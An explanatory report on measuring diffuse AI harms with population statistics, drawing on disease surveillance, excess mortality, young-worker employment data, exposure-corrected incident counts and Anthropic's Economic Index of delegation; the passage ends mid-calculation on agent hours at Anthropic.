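# Population-level indicators for AI harms that no single incident reveals

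## Why some harms appear only in statistics, and how disease surveillance finds them

Population-level indicators of AI harm are statistics about large numbers of people that researchers and governments use to look for damage no single report would show. Most efforts to track AI harm instead collect incidents, which are identifiable events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, such as a driverless car hitting a cyclist or a chatbot leaking its users' private conversations. An incident has a date, and usually a victim and somebody who can report it. But people also attribute to AI some harms that would never appear as incidents. Workers may lose skills they have stopped practising, and young people may find fewer first jobs. If these harms are happening, they happen gradually to a great many people, most of whom could not say that anything had happened to them. A *sentinel indicator*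 is a regularly collected statistic that people watch because a change in it may reveal a harm of this sort. The idea and most of the vocabulary come from public health.

### A cohort that nobody hired

If a thousand firms that each hired ten graduates last year hire nine this year, graduates get a thousand fewer jobs, yet no firm has dismissed anyone. Rejected applicants get the same letter as those rejected the year before, and none of them can know whether they would have been the tenth hire. Only someone who compares the total hires across all thousand firms with last year's total will see the loss.

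Something like this may be happening in the United States. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations, where AI could do or already does many of the tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in this group fell by about 11%, while employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate. Most of the gap appears to come from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call the pattern descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

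Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for a shortfall of young workers in exposed industries using public employment data. They point out that leaving vacancies unfilled shrinks a cohort gradually, whereas dismissals fall on people who already have jobs. In a sample of 21 states, young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by 0.178 log points (roughly 16%) relative to older workers and other industries. The same calculation gives declines of 0.168 for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 0.193 for the 2008–09 recession, before generative AI could have been a cause. Older workers in exposed industries also lost ground in those earlier episodes but seem not to have this time, though the estimate is imprecise. The totals can therefore reveal a shortfall in young workers' employment without identifying its cause.

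A crash is easier to deal with at every step. California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report collisions, and the state also has figures for the miles those vehicles drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) could therefore use collisions per mile. A data leak also leaves evidence, in misplaced files and customers the company can name. Public databases of AI incidents draw largely on news reports, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that they over-represent acute, dramatic events and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones. Compulsory reporting in its current form would not fill this gap. California's scheme for frontier AI developers covers catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a system,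 so a firm that took on nine graduates would have nothing to report.

### What epidemiologists count

Public health agencies have long had to find problems that no individual doctor can see. They do this through surveillance, which means continuously collecting and interpreting health data and quickly passing the results to the people who can act on them. *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006), a World Bank handbook edited by Jamison, Breman, Measham and colleagues, classifies surveillance methods by who reports and what they report.

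In the cheapest form of disease surveillance, hospitals and clinics send routine counts to a health agency. This gives broad coverage, but the agency depends on busy people to fill in forms correctly and on time. The agency can get better data, at a higher cost, by sending its own staff out to collect it. Sentinel surveillance falls between the two. A prearranged sample of reporters, for instance a network of family doctors, agrees to report every case of a defined condition such as influenza, and the agency uses those reports to estimate the trend in the whole population. According to the handbook, sentinel surveillance is excellent at detecting large problems but may miss rare ones, since a new disease can first appear in a town where no sentinel doctor practises.

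The ADP data work much like a sentinel network. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the young-worker figures every month, follows about 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million classifiable workers in November 2022. It is quick, and detailed enough to separate software developers from stock clerks. But it does not represent the whole American labour market, and because it includes only firms with five years of payroll history, it omits young people hired by new companies. If entry-level work were moving from old firms to start-ups, the dashboard would show the jobs lost at old firms but not the new jobs at start-ups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this in their own analysis by including firms that enter or leave the sample, and the divergence remained.

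Agencies can also count symptoms without waiting for a diagnosis, which is called syndromic surveillance. Clinics report cases of diarrhoea, for example, rather than cases of cholera, which would need a laboratory to confirm. This is faster, but a "rash illness" may be rubella or a haemorrhagic fever, and changes in different diseases can cancel out. In the handbook's example, a fall in rotavirus hides a simultaneous rise in cholera because both cause diarrhoea. Most of the statistics that people now propose to watch for AI's effects are syndromic in this sense. Unemployment among graduates has many possible causes, and a rise in the count looks the same whichever one is responsible.

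### Baseline, alert threshold and excess

To judge whether a count is high, an agency compares it with a *baseline*, the level expected if nothing unusual were happening. Statisticians usually estimate the baseline from earlier periods. The *excess* is the observed level minus the baseline. Because counts fluctuate even in quiet times, the agency also sets an *alert threshold* far enough above the baseline that ordinary variation seldom reaches it.

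Take a city where 200 people die in an average week, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the weekly fluctuation) of 10. The health department puts its alert line two standard deviations above the average:

200 + 2 × 10 = 220

One week 235 people die. The count is over the line, so the department investigates. The excess is

235 − 200 = 35

or 17.5% of the baseline. It is not 15, the distance from the line. The line only helps the department decide whether to take the week seriously, and the size of the problem is the distance from what it expected. If the weekly counts follow a bell curve, ordinary weeks will cross 220 about once a year by chance, but a week of 235 or more should turn up less than once in fifty years.

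The department's 235 death certificates list heart failure, pneumonia, strokes and falls, the same causes as in any other week. Nobody could use them to separate the 200 people who would have died anyway from the 35 who would not, because the excess is a property of the total. If the cause was a heatwave and five doctors wrote "heat" on the form, even a careful count of deaths attributed to heat would give five and miss the other 30.

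This is *excess mortality*, and agencies rely on it when they suspect that death certificates are missing a cause. During the pandemic, the National Center for Health Statistics' *Excess Deaths Associated with COVID-19* gave weekly estimates for the United States, using a model that adjusted for seasons and trends. It included deaths from every cause, since a doctor who had not diagnosed COVID-19 would have recorded another cause. A parallel series left out every death whose certificate mentioned the disease, and an excess in that series suggested missed diagnoses or deaths from lack of ordinary care. At first the Center published a range, with excess deaths counted from the average at one end and from the alert line at the other, which in the invented city would give 35 and 15. It later dropped the lower figure because it was likely to understate the toll.

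Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, shows how large a share of deaths can go unattributed. The first official report gave 64 deaths. A later study commissioned by the Puerto Rican government put the toll at 2,975. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* describes a review of the competing estimates that arrived at 3,000 to 3,500 after allowing for people who had left the island. Death certificates were part of the reason for the undercount. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* recounts that few doctors knew how to record a disaster as a factor in a death, and that many people died because treatment or medicines had run out, rather than from drowning or falling masonry. Estimates of the excess have varied considerably with the method. *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States*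 cites official counts for Maria up to 70 times lower than the excess, and combines 16 forecasting models to estimate how many people would have died in each county without the storm.

The expected number of deaths is the weak point of the method because nobody can observe it. When the National Center for Health Statistics lengthened its baseline from four earlier years to six, the expected number rose by 2% on average and the estimated excess fell. In the invented city, the same revision would move the baseline to 204 and the excess to 31, even though the number of actual deaths stayed the same. The Center also had to exclude the pandemic weeks from its baseline, because including them would have counted deaths from the disease as part of the normal level.

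Slow harms make this worse. Suppose the city's weekly average rises by five deaths every year, and the department sets its baseline at the average of the two preceding years. The excess will stay at 7.5, well below the 20 that would raise an alarm. Against a baseline fixed at 200, the count would pass the alarm threshold in the fifth year. A moving baseline could also hide a skill that fades over a decade, or a hiring rate that falls by a few per cent a year. For young workers the starting date also matters, because the pandemic had distorted hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that the relative position of exposed young workers had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, so the later decline is not just a reversal of that distortion.

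Even a reliable estimate of excess deaths doesn't show what caused them. The National Center for Health Statistics warned that some of the excess deaths it estimated during the pandemic might be unrelated to COVID-19, even indirectly, and might instead reflect rising trends in drug overdoses, suicide or heart disease. The effects of AI are harder to isolate than those of Hurricane Maria, because the hurricane had a date of landfall, while AI use has spread over several years as interest rates and many other conditions also changed.

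### Exposure, adoption and outcome

Thirty-five extra deaths a week would devastate a village but go unnoticed across a whole country. Epidemiologists therefore judge harm relative to *exposure*. In this report, exposure means how much contact a person, a job or a population has with AI. Mengesha and colleagues define it as the opportunity for harm to occur.

People can be exposed to AI without using it. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from air pollution research between personal exposure, which people take on by choosing to use an AI tool, and ambient exposure, which reaches them whether they choose it or not. For example, an algorithm may decide the insurance claim of someone who has never opened a chatbot, or set how long they wait in an emergency department. A study that compares users with non-users therefore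 counts many exposed people as unexposed.

An *adoption indicator* measures how much, or in what way, people use AI. In a national survey that Parikh and colleagues analyse, for example, 57% of American adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Such figures can help estimate exposure, but they don't by themselves show whether anyone is worse off. An *outcome indicator* measures something people care about, such as employment, skill or accurate belief, whether or not AI caused any change in it. The Canaries dashboard uses separate measures of exposure, adoption and outcome. Its exposure scores rate how far AI could do an occupation's tasks. Its adoption data, from the AI company Anthropic, record whether people in that occupation hand whole tasks to the company's chatbot or work through them with it. Its outcome is the number of people on the payroll. Only the payroll count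 could register a harm, and the dashboard presents the link between that count and the exposure scores as a correlation.

Indicators also differ in when they change. A lagging indicator, such as deaths from lung cancer, changes after the damage is done, while a leading indicator changes beforehand. Health agencies survey smoking, drinking and exercise because the answers shift long before the hospital figures do. The handbook restricts these surveys to behaviours already known to cause disease or injury. Researchers had to establish the link between cigarettes and cancer before a survey of smokers could serve as a warning. No such link has been established yet for most of the harms that people fear from AI, and Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that even connects AI use with health outcomes. For now, rising AI adoption is a leading indicator of harm only if we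 assume that harm will follow.

An outcome may appear in one group before it appears in another. The Stanford dashboard is named after the canaries that succumbed to gas in coal mines before the miners did, and it reflects the hope that young workers in exposed jobs might feel first what others will feel later. This is still unconfirmed. The lab sees muted signs of the pattern in workers up to the age of 34, but no comparable gap among experienced workers.

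### Canaries in AI policy

The canary metaphor had entered discussions of AI policy some years earlier, for a different purpose. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed canaries as early warnings of what it called transformative AI, meaning advances that could change society in ways that are hard to reverse. These canaries are mostly technological milestones. A group of experts lists the milestones on the way to some event and draws arrows from each one to those it would make possible. They then pick out the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or that all later ones depend on. Progress on these should mean that much else is about to become feasible.

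The paper gives two examples. The first is high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that matches an average adult at economically relevant work. Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts to map how it might develop, and proposed three canaries, including a flexible memory that can store and reuse knowledge. The second is voter manipulation, a social harm for which they suggest a technical canary: progress in software that detects sentiment in text, which might make automated accounts more persuasive. A regulator who monitored this research instead of voters would have more time to act, which is the purpose of a canary. Cremer and Whittlestone would rather spend a little too much on monitoring false alarms than miss a real warning. However, the signal is only useful if the experts correctly identified how one development leads to another, and it doesn't show whether any voters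 have changed their minds.

Later proposals focused on effects on people. In *Needed*, a 2024 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Karine Gentelet complained that European, Canadian and American plans set up guardrails against anticipated threats but no early warning system for what citizens actually experience. She wanted stronger public review of AI systems and easier access to the courts. Both would help people who know that an algorithm has wronged them more than they would help the graduate who was nearly the tenth hire and has no grounds for complaint. Parikh and colleagues propose that population health studies routinely measure AI exposure, as they do diet and exercise, which could in principle detect harms that the people affected never notice.

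### Where the comparison with disease may fail

Surveillance depends on a case definition, a rule that lets different doctors in different years count the same thing. Mengesha and colleagues list it among the core principles that AI monitoring should adopt from epidemiology. Death hardly needs a case definition, but a lost skill or weakened judgement does, and there is no agreed one for either. A programmer who has forgotten the details of a language because a machine now writes it may have lost a valuable skill, or may have lost one that is no longer worth keeping, as most people did with long division. Two researchers who classify such cases differently will produce counts that nobody can compare. They will also lack a baseline, which requires years of earlier counts under the same definition, because nobody was counting most of these harms before chatbots arrived.

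The other difficulty is that AI, unlike a virus, also benefits people. Parikh and colleagues expect that the relation between dose and effect may change direction, with benefits at moderate levels of use and harm at the extremes. The employment figures already show both harm and benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find employment flat or rising in occupations where AI mostly complements workers.

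A total for excess deaths depends on whether shortfalls in some places are allowed to offset excesses in others. When the National Center for Health Statistics calculated its national total, it set every shortfall to zero, so that a state with fewer deaths than expected could not offset a state with more. A national figure that allowed offsetting was about 25% lower. Setting shortfalls to zero was reasonable for deaths, because an apparent shortfall might reflect only late paperwork. The gains from AI may well be real, so an indicator that ignored them would overstate the damage, but one that subtracted them from the losses could show no overall harm even if one group was made worse off for another's benefit.

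## Incident counts corrected for how much AI is in use

Where AI does cause identifiable events, the simplest indicator is the number of them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that contributors build mostly from news articles, held 1,460 incidents in 2026 and is growing quickly. The growth could mean that AI systems are becoming more dangerous, that more people are using them, or that journalists are paying more attention. Abraham and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes all three. They combine by multiplication:

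reported incidents = amount of use × harm per unit of use × share of harms reported

Suppose people use a system a million times in a year, one use in 1,000 does harm, and the press reports one harm in ten. The database then gains 100 incidents. The next year, use quadruples and reported incidents double to 200. If the press still reports one harm in ten, there were 2,000 harms in four million uses, or one in 2,000. The risk per use has halved, although the number of harms has doubled. But if journalists have lost interest and now report one harm in 20, there were 4,000 harms and the risk per use hasn't changed. If they report one in 40, the risk has doubled. Reported incidents per use are the same in all three cases, so we can't use them to work out how the risk changed without knowing what share of harms was reported.

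Mengesha and colleagues give a real example in which the share of incidents reported should be fairly steady, because federal rules require companies to report crashes of self-driving vehicles. Crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but miles driven rose about 3.3-fold, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The mileage is less certain than the crash count because nobody had published a national figure for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated one from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and a rough estimate of its market share.

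Their other main example is weaker. They estimate that American users had about 4 million chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million and 4 million of them, respectively. They calculated the bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by a failure rate inferred from OpenAI's tests of its own models. The apparent large fall in harm per conversation therefore comes from the improvement OpenAI reported, which they also applied to its competitors. Correcting for use adds no independent evidence that harm per conversation fell.

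### The missing denominator

For most kinds of AI harm, nobody knows how much the AI involved is used. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) calls this the field's most important unsolved measurement problem. Santoro, who advised the project behind the phase framework described below, treats self-driving cars as the exception because companies record their miles. Nearly every Fortune 500 company uses software to track job applicants, but employers don't have to disclose when AI helps screen a candidate, and no regulator counts the decisions AI influences.

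In medicine, it isn't even clear what the denominator should be. It could be every output an AI system produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to one, or every patient visit during which a system is running. If 100 hospital stays involve 30,000 outputs, 500 AI-assisted decisions and three injuries, the injury rate is one per 10,000 outputs, six per 1,000 decisions or three per 100 stays. None of these rates would show that AI caused the injuries, which would require a comparison with care given without it.

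Compulsory reporting improves the count of harms but doesn't show how much the AI was used. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a company whose cars drive more miles, or drive in harder conditions, will file more federal crash reports, so the totals can't be used to rank companies by safety.

Counts from voluntary sources also depend on who chooses to publish. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues failures of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its largest block of records comes from a single research site, and companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible in the registry. It also records a malware campaign as one incident, however many victims there were. Databases built from news coverage are skewed towards large, English-speaking companies, a bias that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports in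 its own data.

Even the number of incidents depends on who compiles the list. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor listed 9,218 incidents when the AI Incident Database had 1,460. The OECD monitor automatically groups news articles within a four-day window, so it can count a story as a new incident when newspapers return to it a month later.

Insurers need a usable rate more urgently than most because they must set prices. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) plot a ratio of incidents to usage for frontier AI in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, and urge insurers to pool their private claims data with the public record. They also warn that the technology changes too fast for conventional actuarial models. Even a well-measured rate would then describe systems that customers have stopped using.

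### From a count to a phase

Abraham and colleagues make three corrections to the raw series before they interpret it. The first is for delay. News of an incident may take months to reach the database, so counts for the latest months always look too low. *Nowcasting* scales them up. If past experience suggests that only half of a month's incidents have arrived so far, the analyst doubles the count. The average delay was 170 days for self-driving cars, while the median delay since 2021 was one day for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. McGregor (2026) presented the framework in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, with an appeal to build more such measures.

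Next they divide by exposure, using miles driven or some substitute. Then they try to remove the effect of media attention. For deepfakes they use Google searches for the word, assuming that incidents are more likely to reach the database when the public is interested. For self-driving cars they judge that bursts of coverage were too short to need an adjustment.

A set of rules sorts the remaining monthly series into six phases, each with a different suggested response. The rules use the series' level, measured in standard deviations from its own average, and its slope over three months. Public health agencies used similar phases during the COVID-19 pandemic, when case counts were too unreliable for precise estimates but governments still had to act.

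| Phase | Pattern | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No incidents on record | Passive scanning for early signs |
| Rare occurrence | Sporadic incidents at a very low rate | Early-warning monitoring |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use | Immediate investigation, human review, tighter supervision |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate settles at a high level | Investigation, targeted audits, revised codes of practice |
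| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue at a lower rate and do less damage | Continued enforcement, since controls can fail |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild | Maintenance of controls; this is the long-term goal |

The last four phases are defined by whether controls are working, but the rules use no data on controls. A flat series counts as "mitigated" if it lies below a cut-off and "unmitigated" if it lies above. For self-driving cars, the upper cut-off was 0.3 standard deviations above average, much closer to average than the invented city's alert line of two standard deviations. When Abraham and colleagues raised the cut-off to 0.5, 26 of the 128 months they studied changed from unmitigated to mitigated.

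### The test on self-driving cars

Abraham and colleagues checked the method against California's mandatory collision reports. They took 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, all reported by the press between July 2014 and February 2025, and compared the later part of that series with the state's record. They give the overlap as 85 months and use that figure in their calculations, but the dates they state, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74 months.

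The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting the press series by up to six months in either direction, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

The phases matched no better. The rules put the two series in the same phase in 15.3% of months, or 13 out of 85. Some matches would occur by luck, and given how often each series fell into each phase, the expected figure was 9.7%. *Cohen's kappa* expresses agreement as a share of the possible improvement on chance:

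κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.056 / 0.903 ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a phase worked out from press reports alone is almost no help in determining the phase in the mandatory record.

However, the comparison was somewhat biased against the press data. The press database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so the rules had to classify those months as "no evidenced occurrence". California had at least one collision every month, so it could never be in that phase. The two series could therefore have agreed in at most 39 months, under half of the total. They also counted slightly different things. The press series included incidents outside California, Teslas under human supervision, and a 2017 case involving the Waze navigation app and a wildfire. Some of the disagreement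 must come from these differences rather than from journalists' choices about what to cover.

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet, and the company suspended operations. Its collisions in the state record fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. But the risk level calculated from press reports rose in the six months after the suspension, while the cars were off the road, because the suspension was itself news.

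Abraham and colleagues also divided the press-reported incidents by miles driven in California, for the four years with mileage data. The raw count was flat, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. They took this to suggest that growth in driving, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had been constant, a slope at least this steep would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. The national crash reports in Mengesha and colleagues' example support the same conclusion and are better evidence, even though the mileage was extrapolated.

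### The test on deepfakes

No authority counts deepfakes, so here the method had no true record to match and no real denominator. As a substitute for exposure, Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can star projects that interest them. They added up the stars of eight face-swapping and voice-cloning projects, halving each star's weight every 24 months. A star doesn't show that the person ever ran the program, and the index misses people who make deepfakes with a commercial app.

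They then fitted a model that predicted the monthly number of incidents from this index, Google searches and time, and treated the difference between the observed and predicted numbers as excess risk. Because the model included a time trend, any steady rise in incidents would also have raised the predicted numbers and so reduced the excess.

Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents between March 2017 and September 2025 and found a lasting shift in March 2022. For the next 43 months, excess risk averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the mean. They call this phase "endemic unmitigated", although under their six-phase rules it was "endemic mitigated", because the level was moderate and drifting slightly down. They overrode the rules, arguing that no outside intervention had been shown to reduce deepfake risk at a structural level. That judgement about policy may be sensible, but a reader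 who saw only the label would take it for a measurement.

Roop and FaceFusion, the two popular face-swapping tools whose release the paper links to the March 2022 shift, came out too late to explain it. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Roop's GitHub page dates from 28 May 2023 and FaceFusion's from 17 August 2023. Both dates fit the 2023 surge in raw incidents much better. The timing of the shift is also less certain than a single month suggests. In checks with different settings, it moved to September 2021 or February 2022, and when the series was divided more finely, the risk did not rise clearly above average until January 2023. All these checks still showed a move from low to high risk, so that finding is better supported than the date or the cause.

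The finer division also shows how a doubtful denominator can affect the results. Between February and September 2025 the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period. But GitHub stars, the denominator, had grown so much by then that excess risk was back near its average, and the six-phase rules labelled these months "rare mitigated". Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had really returned to normal or GitHub stars had simply grown faster than the incident count.

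Their estimates of what worked against deepfakes need similar caution. A TikTok policy change in August 2020 appears to have cut the risk by 1.78 standard deviations, a statistically significant result. But the test compared the three months before the change with the three months after, and the database was then gaining about one deepfake incident every three or four months.

### Expert judgement or an automatic trigger

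Given these results, Abraham and colleagues propose that a panel of specialists declare the phase, using the corrected series as one input, rather than a rule that acts whenever a count passes a threshold. They describe the framework's purpose as "structuring expert judgment, not replacing it". Specialists know things the series leaves out, including whether anyone is able to act. For example, Uber stopped its tests after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and regulators knew which company to contact. But nobody can recall a face-swapping program that thousands of anonymous people have already copied.

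Declarations are also in demand, whether or not they are well founded. A blog post from the AI Incident Database stated that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* reported this as the finding of a study.

There is little evidence so far that experts would do better. Abraham and colleagues read the self-driving reports themselves and picked out Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. They say this recovered two of the most important shifts in the mandatory record. The nearest shifts identified by statistical analysis of that record were in December 2021 and August 2023, six and two months earlier. The researchers read the reports after analysing the state's data, so it wasn't a blind test, and no independent panel took part.

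A more serious weakness is that their reasoning assumed companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that changes in risk come mainly from changes in mileage. The corrected count was supposed to reveal harm per mile, but an expert who assumes harm per mile doesn't rise will not notice if it does. Abraham and colleagues accept that their reading identified changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

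### Harms that never become incidents

All of these corrections start from recorded events. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters between a harm and an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The people who run the database must then pick up the report and decide that it is within scope. If each of the six filters let through half the cases, one harm in 64 would reach the database. Some kinds of harm almost never do. Their example is a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes, in a country where English is not the main language. No applicant can afford to challenge it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

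If no one reports a system's harms, the incident count is zero, however widely people use the system and however much damage it does. Dividing zero by a better estimate of use doesn't help. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms that are too diffuse or private for anyone to report, and for harms so common that individual reports add little.

The six-phase rules would also put the thousand firms that each hired nine graduates instead of ten under "no evidenced occurrence". Abraham and colleagues stress that a lack of evidence does not prove that no harm occurred, but the response they suggest for this phase is passive scanning, their lightest option.

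## Indices of AI use and delegation

The companies that run chatbots have the missing figures on use, because every conversation passes through their servers. They can count conversations, sort them by subject and measure *delegation*, which means handing a whole task or decision to an AI system instead of working on it together with the system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published such statistics since 2025 as the Anthropic Economic Index. Almost all of them are adoption indicators, and the most discussed series tracks delegation. More delegation could be an early sign of lost jobs and skills, or it could just mean that the software has improved.

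### How a conversation becomes a data point

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) uses a random sample of 1 million conversations from one week in August 2025, all from free and individual paid accounts on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The sample excluded conversations flagged as possible violations of safety rules, so studying harmful patterns within conversations requires different data. Because the sample was drawn from conversations rather than people, someone who opened 30 chats that week had 30 chances of being included.

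A Claude model then matched each conversation in the sample to a task in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. A request to debug a program counts as a "computer and mathematical" task whether it comes from a professional programmer or a hobbyist. About 36% of conversations fell into that group, but this doesn't mean that 36% of users were programmers.

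The model also gave each conversation one of five labels. In a *directive* conversation, the user hands over a task ("translate this document") and Claude completes it with little discussion. In a *feedback loop*, the user hands over the task but sends back corrections. Anthropic groups these two as automation. It counts the other three as augmentation: *task iteration*, where the user and Claude work on something together; *learning*, where the user asks for information or an explanation; and *validation*, where the user asks for comments on their own work.

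These labels describe a style of conversation and don't show whether anybody's work was replaced. The index records automation when a shopkeeper has Claude translate a brochure that nobody would have paid to translate, and augmentation when a tenant asks Claude to explain a lease instead of paying a lawyer.

Anthropic also turns the counts into exposure scores for occupations. Its study of labour market impacts compares observed exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude, with the share a language model could do in theory. For computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical share was 94%. Observed exposure is lower and should be closer to what workers are experiencing now.

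### Use per person

To compare places of different sizes, Appel and colleagues divide a place's share of Claude conversations by its share of people aged 15 to 64. California had 25.3% of American conversations and about 11.9% of Americans of working age:

25.3 / 11.9 ≈ 2.13

California's share of Claude use was a little over twice its share of the population. An index of 1 would mean that the two shares were equal.

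The baseline here is the rest of the United States, where use is already heavy, with an index of 3.62 against the world. Multiplying California's index by 3.62 puts the state at about 7.7 on the world scale, above Israel, the highest-ranked country at 7.00. Because the index compares shares, it doesn't measure overall growth. If everyone in every state used Claude twice as much, no state's index would change. A state's index could also fall simply because people there switched to a competitor's chatbot.

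Utah's index of 3.78 was second only to the District of Columbia's. Appel and colleagues found that a notable fraction of Utah's use might come from coordinated abuse, and that its directive score was far above average. They judged that this did not substantially affect their overall results, but it may well have inflated Utah's index. A state official who took the index as a sign that local businesses were enthusiastic about AI could have been badly misled.

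Trends in the index can also change quickly. In January 2026, Anthropic estimated that use per person would even out across American states in two to five years. Two months later, with one more round of data, it revised the estimate to five to nine years.

### The turns in the delegation series

The share of directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months, and automation exceeded augmentation for the first time. The trend did not continue in Anthropic's later reports.

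| Conversations from | Result for Claude.ai | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 – January 2025 | 27% directive | First report in the series |
| August 2025 | 39% directive; 49% automation, about 47% augmentation | New classifier; web search and a research mode |
| November 2025 | 45% automation, 52% augmentation | File creation, lasting memory, customised workflows |
| February 2026 | Augmentation up slightly again | More casual users; coding moving to other products |
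| Spring 2026 (June edition) | No overall directive share in the main text | Continuous sampling; chat merged with an agent product |

Part of the first rise came from a change in method. Between rounds, Appel and colleagues switched to a newer Claude model for the labelling. When they relabelled the August conversations with the older model, automation came out at 45% instead of 49%, so the finding that it had overtaken augmentation may depend on which model labelled the conversations. The older model's labels still showed a significant rise in directive conversations, however, and the rise appeared across many kinds of task. People do seem to have been delegating more to Claude, although the report leaves open whether existing users changed their habits or new users brought different ones.

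The reversal in November is harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that automation had fallen by four points, which is no larger than the gap between the two classifiers on identical conversations. Anthropic suggested that new features had encouraged people to stay involved in the work.

By February the mix of users was changing too. Anthropic's March report, *Learning curves* (2026), found that personal use had risen from 35% to 42% of conversations since November, while coursework had dropped from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. The slight increase in augmentation came from more learning and validation. Questions about sports results and the weather had also become more common, and since the learning label covers requests for information, these questions may account for some of the apparent growth in collaboration. But new users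 would have lowered the augmentation share, because people who had joined within the previous six months were much more likely to delegate than longer-standing users. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the net effect.

Work moving between products could matter more than any of this. Suppose people bring 1,000 jobs to a chatbot and delegate 400 of them, or 40%. Then they move 250 of the delegated jobs to a separate coding agent. The chatbot now handles 750 jobs, 150 of them delegated, so its delegation rate has halved to 20%, even though people still delegate 400 of the 1,000 jobs.

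Coding was moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions found that users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with it. In the June 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic scored the autonomy people gave Claude from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork, its agent for more general work. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more when producing the same kind of output, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. The gap persisted when the same class of model did the work, so Claude Code users choosing better models can't explain it.

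Business traffic is also an ambiguous measure of delegation. In August 2025, 77% of use through Claude's API, which lets companies build the model into their own software, followed an automation pattern. That figure had dropped sharply by February 2026, but by then a large share of the traffic came from Claude Code, which splits a coding job into many small calls that the index labels as separate tasks. A single delegated project may therefore appear as dozens of tasks, some of which would not look like delegation.

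The chat series therefore gives some confidence that directive use of Claude.ai rose during 2025. It can't show that delegation then levelled off, because much of the work most suited to delegation was leaving Claude.ai.

### Anthropic as a sentinel site

Studying a single workplace avoids some of these problems because researchers can follow the same people across every product they use. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's staff in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They argue that the company could be a leading indicator for the wider economy because it has rebuilt its work around AI. They are treating it as a sentinel site, to use a term from disease surveillance.

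One study found that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains the calculation and gives a ratio of 19 for the research departments. The agent hours cover only interactive sessions that an employee started. They include the running time of every subagent (a helper that an agent launches to do part of the job) and exclude waits of more than 30 minutes. The human hours are the number of employees multiplied by 40 hours a week.

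An employee who keeps six agents running throughout a 40-hour week would match the company's ratio:

(6 × 40) / 40 = 6

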